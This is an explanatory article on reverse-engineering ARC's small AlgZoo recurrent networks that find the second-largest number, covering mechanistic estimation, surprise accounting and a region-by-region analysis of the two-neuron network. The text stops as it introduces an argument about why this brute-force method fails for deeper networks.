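# Reverse-engineering small recurrent networks: isolated neuron subcircuits, feature directions and the limits of brute-force explanation

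## Small recurrent networks that find the second-largest number

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its hidden state, from each item to the next. It applies the same weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, at every step. Engineers once used large RNNs for translation and speech recognition. The RNNs in this section have only between ten and a few hundred weights, and they do a task that a programmer could code in a few lines.

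Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks from their weights and internal activity, have found small recurrent networks much harder to understand completely than their size suggests, even when all the weights fit on a page. Their main test case is a family of networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, released in January 2026. Each network takes in a list of numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest, called the second argmax. For the list 0.3, −1.1, 2.0, 0.9, the answer is position 3, counting from zero, because 0.9 is the second-largest number.

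### The network and its weights

Every network in the family has the same design, which ARC's *AlgZoo* sets out in three lines of algebra. The network M(d,n) has d hidden neurons, meaning that its hidden state is a list of d numbers, and it reads n inputs x(0), …, x(n−1). Its weights sit in three matrices:

- Whi, of size d × 1, holds one weight per neuron and fixes how strongly the current input pushes that neuron up or down.
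- Whh, of size d × d, fixes how the neurons' present values feed into their next values. Row i lists what neuron i receives.
- Woh, of size n × d, turns the final hidden state into n scores, one for each position.

The hidden state starts at zero, h(0) = 0, and for t = 0, …, n−1 the network computes

h(t+1) = ReLU(Whh h(t) + Whi x(t)).

ReLU is the function that keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one by zero, applied to each neuron separately. After the last input the network outputs

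logits = Woh h(n).

The logits are the n scores, and the position with the highest score is the network's answer.

The matrices have d + d² + nd parameters in total, or d(1+d+n). The three networks that ARC examines in detail, M(2,2), M(4,3) and M(16,10), have 10, 32 and 432 parameters respectively. In M(16,10), Whh accounts for 256 of the 432 weights, so most of what there is to explain is how the neurons act on one another.

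Whi and Whh are the same at every step, and no input indicates how far along the sequence the network is, so positions enter only through the rows of Woh. A programmer would store the two largest values so far and their positions, and update all four with an if-statement. The network can't store positions directly, so repeated use of the same two matrices has to make its final hidden state depend on how many steps ago the second-largest number arrived.

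ARC trained the networks with softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among options. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability at the correct position, so it is close to zero when that probability is near one and grows large as the probability falls towards zero. ARC also added a little weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero.

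However, ARC sets out to explain accuracy, which is the share of sequences on which the highest logit falls at the right position when each input is drawn from the standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Random guessing would score 50% on two numbers and 10% on ten. The trained networks score almost 100% for M(2,2), 98.5% for M(4,3) and 95.3% for M(16,10).

### One sequence worked by hand

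The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a two-neuron network whose weights ARC wrote by hand after studying the trained M(2,2). Its input weights are +1 for neuron 0 and −1 for neuron 1. The rows of Whh are (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and the rows of Woh are (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). The sequence has only two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one.

Take the sequence 0.5, 1.2.

| Step | Input | Before ReLU | New hidden state |
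|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | h(1) = (0.5, 0) |
| t = 1 | 1.2 | (−0.5 + 1.2, 0.5 − 1.2) = (0.7, −0.7) | h(2) = (0.7, 0) |

The logits are 0.7 for position 0 and −0.7 for position 1, so the network correctly outputs position 0. Swapping the two inputs gives h(2) = (0, 0.7), which swaps the logits and changes the output to position 1.

The second neuron matters when the first input is negative, though it looks idle in the table. For the sequence −1, 0.3, the values before ReLU at the first step are (−1, 1), so neuron 0 drops to zero and neuron 1 holds the 1. Neuron 0 alone would lose the first input, but the value of neuron 0 minus the value of neuron 1 is always x(0) after one step. At the second step, neuron 0 therefore receives x(1) − x(0) and neuron 1 receives x(0) − x(1), and the logits equal these two differences. This handcrafted network is correct on every pair of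 unequal numbers.

### Linear regions and activation patterns

ReLU is the only part of the calculation that is not multiplication or addition. At each step, it either lets a neuron's value through or sets it to zero. The activation pattern of an input sequence is the record of which neurons are positive and which are zero at each step. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, neuron 0 is positive and neuron 1 is zero at both steps. For −1, 0.3, neuron 1 is positive at the first step and neuron 0 is positive at the second.

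Once the pattern is known, ReLU can be replaced by multiplication with a matrix D(t) that has ones and zeros on its diagonal, a one for each neuron that is positive after reading x(t). For a sequence of two numbers this gives

logits = Woh D(1) [Whh D(0) Whi x(0) + Whi x(1)],

which is a weighted sum of the inputs with fixed coefficients. Longer sequences work the same way, with one more factor of Whh and one more D for every further step that an input has to pass through. A set of inputs that share an activation pattern is called a linear region, because on it the whole network reduces to a linear function.

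The handcrafted network has four linear regions, which depend on whether x(0) is positive and on which of the two inputs is larger. Its weights are balanced so that the same formula holds in all four. In a trained network, the coefficients generally change from one region to the next, and a formula that gets the order of the inputs right in one region may get it slightly wrong in another.

Within a single region, one can understand a network of this kind by multiplying out the matrices and reading off the coefficients. The whole network is harder to understand because of the number of regions and the way they fit together. The activation pattern of M(2,2) has four entries (two neurons at two steps), and that of M(16,10) has 160.

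### Scaling the inputs

Many neural networks also have biases, constants that they add to each neuron before applying ReLU. These networks have none, and this makes the geometry much simpler. For any positive number c, ReLU(ca) = c ReLU(a). The hidden state starts at zero, so if every input is multiplied by c then h(1) is multiplied by c, hence h(2) is too, and so on up to the logits:

logits(cx) = c · logits(x).

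The network therefore gives the same answer for the sequences (0.5, 1.2) and (5, 12), with logits ten times as large for the second. If we treat a sequence of n numbers as a vector, only the vector's direction affects the answer. The task has the same property, because multiplying every number in a list by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

Each linear region is therefore a wedge with its tip at the origin. For two inputs, as ARC notes, rays from the origin separate the regions, so a full map of the network amounts to a circle cut into arcs.

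The test inputs are independent standard Gaussian draws, which favour no direction over any other, so the accuracy of M(d,n) equals the fraction of all directions in which the network is right. For M(2,2) this is a fraction of a circle, and for M(16,10) it is a fraction of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The weights determine this fraction, so one could in principle calculate it without running the network on any examples.

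The training loss does depend on the length of the arrow, because larger logits mean more confident probabilities. Doubling Woh changes the loss but leaves every answer the same. ARC acknowledges that the networks were trained to minimise loss but are being explained in terms of accuracy, and sets the difference aside because the two are closely related. That seems reasonable for networks this accurate, but it means that some features of the weights may have more to do with confidence than with getting the answer right.

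### Rescaling the neurons

Because of the same property of ReLU, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by a positive constant and dividing all the weights out of it by the same constant doesn't change what the network computes. The neuron's value grows or shrinks, but its effect on the rest of the network stays the same.

To do this for all neurons at once, pick positive constants c(0), …, c(d−1) and let C be the diagonal matrix that contains them. The new matrices are

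Whi′ = C Whi,  Whh′ = C Whh C⁻¹,  Woh′ = Woh C⁻¹.

Rescaling multiplies the weight from neuron j to neuron i by c(i)/c(j), which leaves a neuron's weight to itself unchanged. Each hidden state h(t) becomes C h(t), and C⁻¹ cancels C in the last step, so the logits are identical. The constants must be positive because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) does not generally hold when c is negative.

The handcrafted network can serve as a check. Doubling neuron 0's activations turns the input weights into (2, −1), the rows of Whh into (−1, 2) and (0.5, −1), and the rows of Woh into (0.5, −1) and (−0.5, 1). On the sequence 0.5, 1.2, the hidden states are (1, 0) and then (1.4, 0), and the logits are still 0.7 and −0.7.

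These new weights look less orderly than the old ones, though they define the same function. Nothing in particular pushes training toward the orderly version, so arbitrary scales can hide a simple pattern in the raw trained weights. For M(2,2), ARC chooses the constants so that every input weight becomes +1 or −1. This means setting c(i) = 1/|Whi(i)|, which works as long as no input weight is zero. A neuron with an input weight close to zero, such as one in M(16,10), needs a different convention. After rescaling, a weight close to 1 in Whh means that the receiving neuron takes in the sending neuron's value almost unchanged, in units that both share with the input.

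The parameter count also slightly overstates how much there is to explain. Each neuron can be rescaled without changing the function, so the ten parameters of M(2,2) reduce to eight numbers and the signs of the two input weights.

### AlgZoo and the reason for its release

The second-argmax networks are one of four families in AlgZoo, a collection of RNNs and transformers that ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks, with a different task for each family. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent by far the most time on the second-argmax family. In *AlgZoo*, the 26 January post announcing the collection, Hilton (2026) credits the work to several ARC researchers, along with visitors and collaborators. They report that the largest network they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They have put substantial effort into the 432-parameter network but have not reached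 the same level of understanding.

Zihao Chen trained and first analysed that 432-parameter network before ARC had standardised its code, so it is slightly separate from the official collection. AlgZoo also includes networks with the same architecture from five other training runs, and ARC thinks a good method should work on those too. Testing a method on them gives some protection against an explanation that fits one set of weights by luck.

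The release came out of a dispute over what interpretability research should aim for. The ambitious side wants to "fully understand how neural networks work", as the essay *an ambitious vision for interpretability* puts it, partly in the hope that this knowledge will still apply to future systems very unlike present ones. The pragmatic side thinks complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach and judges partial understanding by whether it helps with concrete safety problems in current models. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and a 2025 talk by the team's Neel Nanda, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, both defend this view.

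ARC sides with the ambitious camp but thinks the field has put too little work into "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with understanding fragments of enormous ones. Some earlier studies took the first approach with networks trained to balance parentheses or do modular addition, but ARC thinks the field is still nowhere near a full understanding of the AlgZoo networks. It argues that before researchers can understand a language model with billions of parameters, they will probably have to find it easy to understand one with a few hundred. If that proves very hard, they will at least have learned something about the size of the larger problem.

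ARC also makes the stronger claim that fully understanding these networks is practically a prerequisite for the ambitious programme in language models, since language models can easily perform the same tasks. This claim is less secure. A language model may find the second-largest number by a quite different method, and a network with only 16 neurons for ten positions may have had to pack its computation more tightly than a larger one would, so it is not necessarily simpler per parameter. Still, it would be odd to expect the field to explain a large system completely when it cannot do so for a small one whose weights are all visible and whose task is exactly defined. ARC suspects that the field has neglected these networks partly because of confusion about what would count as a complete explanation.

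## What it takes to explain a trained network

ARC takes an explanation of a trained network to be a mechanistic estimate of the loss it was trained to minimise, or of its accuracy in the case of the second-argmax networks. An estimate is mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's weights and structure rather than generalised from runs on sample inputs.

By this definition, an explanation can be valid but nearly worthless. M(16,10) chooses among ten positions, so one could estimate without looking at any weights that it is right 10% of the time. ARC counts this as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. It uses only one structural fact, the number of outputs, and assumes that nothing else favours the correct position. The true accuracy is 95.3%, so the estimate is off by about 85 percentage points. ARC judges an estimate by comparing its error with the computation it took or,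 for a stricter standard, by counting the coincidences that the explanation relies on or leaves unexplained.

### Deduction from the weights

The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is by induction. One runs it on a thousand random sequences, counts 953 correct answers, and concludes that it is right about 95% of the time on untested sequences. This shows that the high accuracy has some reason but, as ARC points out in *Competing with sampling*, not what that reason is.

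An example adapted from the same essay shows how strict mechanistic estimation is. Suppose a function takes 20-bit strings, so it has about a million possible inputs, and a rough look at its structure suggests an average output of zero. Someone runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the runs show only the outputs for those hundred inputs, and nothing in the known structure links them to the rest. If the function does return 1 on every input, ARC believes there is a short explanation for this, but a mechanistic estimate can't be 1 until someone finds that explanation.

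ARC has in mind networks whose failures are too rare to measure by sampling. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million, and the structure of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this, while estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million runs in total. Estimating the accuracy of M(16,10) is a practice problem, and sampling can check the answer in a second.

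In a personal update from June 2026, a researcher at ARC concedes that nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely. The researcher offers a working rule that an explanation should never assume unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the parts of a network as well as the whole, so seeing two neurons rise and fall together on a hundred samples doesn't justify concluding that they generally do. It allows random choices, such as which inputs to examine closely, as long as nobody treats those inputs as representative.

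A mechanistic estimate is also a weaker claim than a proof. ARC's objection to proofs, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that they need a worst-case bound on every interaction between parts of the network, including incidental ones. Its evidence comes from Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved several lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. Checking every input gave the tightest bound, and shorter proofs gave looser ones. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, analysed the same transformer but approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and his estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were. The estimates are not certain, because the method treats whatever nobody has examined as random, much as one might guess that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. A newly discovered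 pattern can overturn the result.

### Error against computing cost

A mechanistic estimate should get closer to the truth as more computation goes into it. ARC therefore compares the estimate's mean squared error with that of sampling for a given amount of computation. The figures below for M(16,10) are rough calculations from the network's size and accuracy, not ARC's own.

Score each run 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A score like this with average p has variance p(1 − p), which here is 0.953 × 0.047 ≈ 0.045. Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, so

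mean squared error ≈ 0.045/N.

One run has ten steps, each with 256 multiplications for Whh and 16 for Whi, and ends with another 160 for Woh, for a total of about 2,900. A million multiplications therefore allow roughly 350 runs, which give a mean squared error of about 0.00013, or a typical error (its square root) of about 1.1 percentage points. Reducing the typical error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many multiplications.

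Sampling is hard to beat even with very little compute. A single run, with a typical error of 21 points, does better than the 10% guess. Someone who works out from the weights that the network picks out the second-largest number, and so estimates its accuracy at 100%, is off by 4.7 points. On average, 21 random runs, which take about 60,000 multiplications, would do slightly better. An explanation therefore has to identify the algorithm the network approximates and also account for how often the approximation fails.

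An estimate for one network could be right by luck, so ARC wants a method to match sampling on average over several training runs. A check that takes less compute is to add enough noise to one network's weights to change its accuracy substantially, and average the method's squared error over many such noisy copies.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always keep up with sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In its fuller statement, every architecture has an estimator that takes in the network's weights, a written explanation of the network's structure and a tolerance ε. For any weights there has to be an explanation, no longer than some fixed multiple of the weights themselves, with which the estimator meets three conditions at every tolerance:

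- It takes no longer than some constant times 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- It is mechanistic.

If ε² = 1/N, these are the compute and the error of sampling N times. For M(16,10) with N = 350, the limit on the squared error is the 0.00013 given above.

So far this has a loophole, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context and a remainder. The estimator has to give the average output over the remainder for a randomly chosen context, and its estimates have to be as accurate as sampling when averaged over contexts. With a second-argmax network, one might ask for the accuracy on sequences that start with each of many different numbers, so that a single memorised figure would be of little use.

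ARC believes the principle mainly because a large gap between a naive estimate and the truth must have a cause. For example, a simple calculation might suggest that a circuit of logic gates with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.5, when the real average is about 0.49. Sampling can detect the gap with about 10,000 runs, but a mechanistic method has to find its cause. Perhaps several gates share inputs, which makes their outputs correlated, and the explanation can describe this. Or perhaps only ten of the 100 bits matter, and the circuit just happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to identify the ten bits, and the estimator can check the combinations.

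This principle is plausible but unproven, and it can't be fully formal until "mechanistic" is defined. In an earlier attempt to formalise such estimators, ARC rejected one definition of what it means for their errors to be unpredictable and left open which definition is right. ARC has since beaten sampling on some wide networks with random weights, but *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) lists trained networks as a key remaining challenge. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, describes his team's attempts to estimate the chance of rare outputs from transformer language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the model's internals beat plain sampling but lost to more sophisticated sampling methods.

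The principle also concerns only whether a good explanation exists, not how hard it is to find. In ARC's stronger version, one algorithm builds the explanation while another trains the network, and the two take comparable time. This part of the programme is much less developed. ARC said in its June 2026 update that its researchers don't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. For M(16,10), ARC says it would consider just matching sampling a major breakthrough.

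### Surprise accounting

Even an estimate that matched sampling might leave a good deal unexplained. For full understanding ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures how surprising the network's performance still is to someone who has the explanation. The unit is the bit. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling a fair coin toss carries one. As ARC defines it,

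total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation covers every check that could have failed but happened to work. The surprise given the explanation depends on how likely the network's performance would be by chance if one knew only the explanation.

To illustrate the counting, suppose a box has four switches and a lamp that is on in all 16 settings of the switches. The box contains two relays. Each relay is controlled by one of the switches and closes either when that switch is on or when it is off. In some boxes of this make, the lamp lights if either relay is closed, and in others only if both are.

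| What one has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 16 bits, one for each setting | 16 bits |
| One closed relay is enough | 1 bit | 16 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 6.6 bits | 7.6 bits |
| The relays also follow the same switch, in opposite ways | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

In the middle row, the lamp would be on three-quarters of the time if each relay followed a random switch. In the last row, the second relay follows the same switch as the first, which had a one-in-four chance and takes 2 bits to specify. It also responds the opposite way, which had an even chance and takes 1 bit. One relay is therefore always closed, so the lamp is always on and its behavior needs no further explanation.

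ARC considers a network fully understood when an explanation's total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation that selected the network. If the total is higher, a better explanation might exist. Suppose the builder wired boxes at random and kept the first one whose lamp never went out. One box in 16 qualifies, so this selection amounts to 4 bits of optimisation. The best explanation also totals 4 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one.

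ARC's worked example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. The total is 256 bits with no explanation. It falls to about 107 if the explanation uses the type of the last gate, and to 23 if it uses the fact that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. For the trained network M(2,2), ARC counts about 40 bits.

Both sides of the comparison are harder to measure for trained networks. Gradient descent doesn't draw networks at random until one works, so we know only that the bits of optimisation are fewer than the bits the weights take up. The surprise of a check also depends on which alternatives one considers. There are 16 possible rules for combining two relays, and if the box could have used any of them, noticing the right one would have taken 4 bits instead of 1. Surprise accounting is therefore better for showing that an explanation is far too long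 than for deciding a close case.

### Readable accounts and interventions

ARC notes that almost all other interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that a human can follow. The explanations ARC seeks may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, since they are meant for an algorithm. If a long file of correlations, all derived from the weights, allowed an estimator to match sampling on M(16,10), the file would pass ARC's test even if nobody who studied it could say how the network finds the second-largest number. Under surprise accounting, a lookup table would likewise count as the explanation of a network that memorises facts, provided no other explanation had a lower total. Many researchers would not consider either one even the start of an explanation.

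Conversely, a readable account can be correct and informative without yielding an estimate of the network's accuracy. ARC can describe with short formulas what several neurons in M(16,10) compute, but it considers its explanation incomplete because it has not turned those formulas into an adequate estimate of the accuracy. This standard seems a little harsh, since a reader learns far more about the network from the formulas than from the 10% guess.

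Still, readable accounts are easy to overrate, and a numerical measure can show when they fall short. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic opens by complaining that current work leaves much of the models' performance unexplained. Readable accounts also depend on the same default assumptions as mechanistic estimates, though these usually go unstated. ARC gives the example of an image network in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds another. Researchers take the connection to be the source of the later neuron's behaviour and assume that no third neuron cancels its effect, which the connection alone can't show.

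Experiments can help catch an account that is readable but false. A researcher changes something inside the network, for example by holding one neuron at zero, and checks whether the output changes as the account predicts. Keane, who worked on M(16,10) after the release, found that removing almost any neuron badly damages the network's accuracy. This counts against any account in which most neurons are idle. Keane also observed that when the largest number arrives before the second-largest, a different set of neurons drops to zero for each possible gap between them.

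Neither finding would count for much under ARC's rule, because both generalise from the inputs Keane ran. To use the pattern of zeros in a mechanistic estimate, one would have to derive it from the weights. But an estimate can pass ARC's tests without any such experiment, and it could get the overall accuracy right because two mistakes about individual neurons cancel. Testing the method on many noisy copies of the network makes this less likely, though intervening on those neurons would be a more direct check.

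ARC's demand seems fair for networks this small, at least as a test of complete understanding, because everything a deduction would need is available. It is less clear that it suits someone who needs to know by next month why a language model gives a particular wrong answer. That person may find a readable account that holds up under a few interventions more useful than an accurate average.

ARC doesn't claim to meet that need. It regards its analysis of the second-argmax networks as fairly traditional interpretability, and mainly as a warm-up for developing algorithms that would produce the estimates themselves. ARC describes its overall approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

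## Explaining a two-neuron network by checking every region

The trained network M(2,2) has 10 parameters and picks the wrong position for about one in 13,000 input pairs. Each pair is a point in a plane, so a person can work out by hand what the network does in every part of that plane. ARC explains the network this way and is fairly confident that it fully understands the network.

### The rescaled weights

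Rescaling both neurons so that their input weights become +1 and −1 puts the weights of M(2,2) into the following form:

- Whi is (+1, −1).
- The rows of Whh are (−p, q′) and (q, −p′), where p and p′ are greater than 0 and at most 1, and q and q′ are at least 1.
- The rows of Woh have the signs (+, −) and (−, +).

Each neuron therefore inhibits itself with a strength of at most 1 and excites the other with a strength of at least 1. Here p and q are the strengths of the signals neuron 0 sends, and p′ and q′ are the strengths of those neuron 1 sends.

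The network's answer depends only on which logit is larger, so it is enough to follow the difference

Δ = (logit for position 1) − (logit for position 0).

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. Δ should therefore be negative when x(1) is larger and positive when x(0) is larger. If a and b are the final values of neurons 0 and 1, then

Δ = s·b − r·a,

where r is the first column of Woh, top entry minus bottom entry, and s is the second column, bottom entry minus top. The signs of Woh make both r and s positive. Neuron 0 thus pushes the answer towards position 0, and neuron 1 pushes it towards position 1.

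### The six regions

Suppose first that x(0) is positive. After one step, neuron 0 holds x(0) and neuron 1 holds zero. At the second step, before ReLU, neuron 0 receives x(1) − p·x(0) and neuron 1 receives q·x(0) − x(1). After ReLU, neuron 0 is positive if x(1) > p·x(0), and neuron 1 is positive if x(1) < q·x(0). The lines x(1) = p·x(0) and x(1) = q·x(0) cut this half of the plane into three wedges. Because p is at most 1 and q is at least 1, the diagonal x(0) = x(1) lies between them.

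If x(0) is negative, neuron 1 holds −x(0) after the first step. Neuron 0 then receives x(1) − q′·x(0), and neuron 1 receives p′·x(0) − x(1). The diagonal again lies in the middle of three wedges, but q′·x(0) is now its lower boundary because x(0) is negative.

Substituting these values into the formula for Δ gives all six cases:

| x(0) | x(1) | Positive at the end | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above q·x(0) | neuron 0 | rp·x(0) − r·x(1) |
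| positive | between p·x(0) and q·x(0) | both | (rp + sq)·x(0) − (r + s)·x(1) |
| positive | below p·x(0) | neuron 1 | sq·x(0) − s·x(1) |
| negative | above p′·x(0) | neuron 0 | rq′·x(0) − r·x(1) |
| negative | between q′·x(0) and p′·x(0) | both | (rq′ + sp′)·x(0) − (r + s)·x(1) |
| negative | below q′·x(0) | neuron 1 | sp′·x(0) − s·x(1) |

In the four regions where only one neuron ends up positive, the signs of the weights and their sizes relative to 1 are enough to guarantee the right answer. If only neuron 0 is positive, Δ equals −r·a, which is negative, so the network answers position 0. This happens only above the diagonal, where x(1) is the larger input and position 0 is correct. If only neuron 1 is positive, Δ equals s·b, which is positive, so the network answers position 1. This happens only below the diagonal, where position 1 is correct.

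Where both neurons are positive, they push in opposite directions, and the answer depends on how well they balance. For positive x(0), we can write

Δ = (r + s)(m·x(0) − x(1)), with m = (rp + sq)/(r + s).

The network switches its answer at the line x(1) = m·x(0), but it should switch at x(1) = x(0). Since m is a weighted average of p and q, the switch always falls inside the middle wedge. For negative x(0), the corresponding slope is m′ = (rq′ + sp′)/(r + s). The network is perfect if m and m′ both equal 1. Otherwise, it is wrong exactly on the pairs between the diagonal and the line where it switches.

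Some invented weights show how this can happen. Let p = 0.6, q = 1.2, p′ = 0.8, q′ = 1.4, r = 1 and s = 2. Then m = (0.6 + 2.4)/3 = 1 and m′ = (1.4 + 1.6)/3 = 1, so the network always answers correctly. Raising q to 1.3 raises m to about 1.07. On the pair (1, 1.05), neuron 0 then ends at 0.45 and neuron 1 at 0.25, so Δ = 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05, and the network answers position 1 although the second number is larger. It still answers correctly on a pair further from the diagonal, such as (1, 1.2).

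### From the mismatch to the error rate

ARC finds that the two coefficients in each middle region of the trained network agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048), so m and m′ each differ from 1 by about δ = 1/2¹¹.

A line with slope m makes an angle of arctan(m) with the horizontal axis, and the diagonal makes an angle of π/4. Near a slope of 1, a small change in slope changes the angle by half as much, so the switching line misses the diagonal by about δ/2 radians. The same happens on the negative side. Together, the two slivers of wrong answers cover about δ radians of a full turn of 2π. The inputs are Gaussian and favour no direction, so the error rate is

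δ/2π = 1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/12,900.

ARC rounds this to 1 in 13,000 and reports that it is very close to the error rate measured by running the network. Each sliver is about 0.014 degrees wide.

Without the two close matches, the guarantee would be much weaker. The signs and size ranges alone allow m and m′ to be any positive numbers, so the switching line could miss the diagonal by almost 45 degrees on each side, and the network could be wrong on almost a quarter of all pairs. These checks therefore prove only that the accuracy is above 75%. Proving a higher accuracy depends on the balance between the neurons in the two middle regions.

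### The cost compared with sampling

Once m and m′ are known, the accuracy follows directly:

accuracy = 1 − (|arctan(m) − π/4| + |arctan(m′) − π/4|)/2π.

Working this out from the ten weights takes at most a few dozen operations. ARC's published estimate uses a rounded figure, 1 part in 2¹¹, but ARC notes that computing the coefficients exactly would give the accuracy to within the computer's rounding error.

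Random sampling is an inefficient way to measure this network's error rate because errors are rare. If the error rate is e, then N random runs estimate it with a typical uncertainty of about √(e/N). Reducing that uncertainty to e itself takes 1/e runs, or about 13,000. At 16 multiplications per run, this requires roughly 200,000 multiplications, and the estimate is barely precise enough to distinguish the network from a perfect one. Estimating the error rate to within a tenth of its value takes a hundred times as many runs, about 1.3 million. ARC estimates that sampling would need tens of thousands of samples to match its own estimate.

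*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* gives the example of a one-dimensional integral. Averaging the function at random points would estimate the integral, but using a formula for the answer, if one exists, takes far less computation. M(2,2) is almost exactly this case, since its accuracy is the total length of a few arcs on a circle and the weights determine where each arc begins and ends.

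### Counting the surprise

ARC also applies surprise accounting, which adds up the bits for every check that could have failed and for whatever the explanation leaves unexplained. Rescaling the neurons and deriving the six formulas cost nothing, because both steps work whatever the exact weights are. The rest of ARC's count is as follows:

| Source of surprise | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten parameters | 10 |
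| Whether each of the four entries of Whh is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| Agreement to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two middle regions | 22 |
| The accuracy, given the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Each close match counts for 11 bits because ARC treats it as a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2¹¹.

This count is slightly too high. In the four outer regions, the ratio of the two coefficients is p, q, p′ or q′, so checking which coefficient is larger repeats the earlier comparison of Whh with 1, and 4 bits are redundant. The answer also depends on Woh only through r and s, so only two signs matter there instead of four. Swapping the labels of the two neurons changes nothing, which saves one more bit. The total is then about 33 bits.

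The 22 bits for the close matches are harder to reduce. Without those two checks, we would know only that m and m′ were positive. If every permitted direction for the two switching lines were equally likely, the chance of an error rate as low as the real one would be about one in five million, which is again 22 bits. The checks make the accuracy estimate far more precise but hardly change the total surprise, because they only move those bits from the unexplained part to the explanation.

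Using a symmetry between the neurons would probably add more work to the explanation than it removed, unless the symmetry itself had a simple cause. If p = p′, q = q′ and r = s, then m and m′ are equal, so one close match implies the other. But the explanation would have to establish three near-equalities to avoid establishing one.

### Whether 40 bits matches the optimisation

ARC says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" the optimisation that selected the network, though it doesn't measure that optimisation. Its reason is that making the coefficients in the middle regions nearly equal probably took some optimisation during training. Such a match is ARC's condition for full understanding.

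The comparison was easier for ARC's logic circuit. Its builder chose one half at random, then copied and negated it, and so knew that, barring a fluke, there was no further structure to find. Nobody built M(2,2) that way. Its weights take up 320 bits at the usual 32 bits per number, but that upper limit is too loose to test the claim.

Another approach is to ask how often random weights would do as well. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates a similar probability: the chance that weights drawn from the starting distribution would land in a neighbourhood around a trained network where behaviour stays nearly the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or roughly 1.2 billion bits. No one could find such a network by drawing at random, so Scherlis and Belrose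 start from the trained weights, move outwards in random directions and measure how far they can go before the behaviour changes too much.

M(2,2) is small enough that a computer could draw random networks and count how many are as accurate as the trained one. If the right figure is between 33 and 40 bits, that should be between one in ten billion and one in a trillion. Each network takes very little arithmetic to check, so drawing that many is feasible. This method would also suit ARC's question better than measuring a neighbourhood around one set of weights, since any equally accurate network should count, wherever its weights lie.

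Even so, the count would measure how rare good networks are, which may differ from how much selection training applied. Gradient descent could reach some good networks much more easily than others. Scherlis and Belrose discuss whether training picks networks in proportion to their share of the space of possible weights, adjusted for their loss, and they think the strongest version of this idea is probably false for real networks. *Path-SGD*, a 2015 paper on optimisation, gives one reason for caution. Gradient descent treats a rescaled network differently from the original, and the two can compute very different functions after a single update.

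ARC's claim still seems about right. Most of the surprise comes from two close matches that random weights would very rarely produce and that training would tend to improve. But a gap of a few bits in either direction would not be surprising, and if good networks were as common as one in ten billion, the lower count of 33 bits would fit better than ARC's 40.

ARC calls the analysis "pretty brute force" and accepts it as full understanding only because there are few regions to check. The number of regions grows exponentially as networks get deeper.

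### A perfect network written by hand

The simplest way to remove the remaining errors is to set p, q, p′ and q′ to 1. This makes m and m′ equal to 1 for any r and s, so the two boundaries in each half of the plane fall on the diagonal and the middle regions disappear. Setting the rows of Woh to (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) as well gives ARC's handcrafted network.

At the second step, the network's two neurons receive z = x(1) − x(0) and −z, whatever the sign of x(0). The logit for position 0 is therefore ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and the logit for position 1 is −z. The network can fail only when x(0) and x(1) are equal, which has probability zero for Gaussian draws, so its accuracy is 100%.

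Other weights are also perfect. The invented network with p = 0.6 and q = 1.2 was always right, though it still had all six regions. After rescaling, accuracy depends on five numbers (p, q, p′, q′ and the ratio of r to s), and perfection requires only that m = 1 and m′ = 1. Two equations in five unknowns leave a three-dimensional family of perfect networks, so training can come within 1 part in 2¹¹ of perfection without bringing any single weight close to its handcrafted value.

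## Why checking every region fails as networks grow

Checking regions one at a time worked for M(2,2) because it has only six. Spelled out, the argument with which ARC rules out this method for much deeper networks has four steps:

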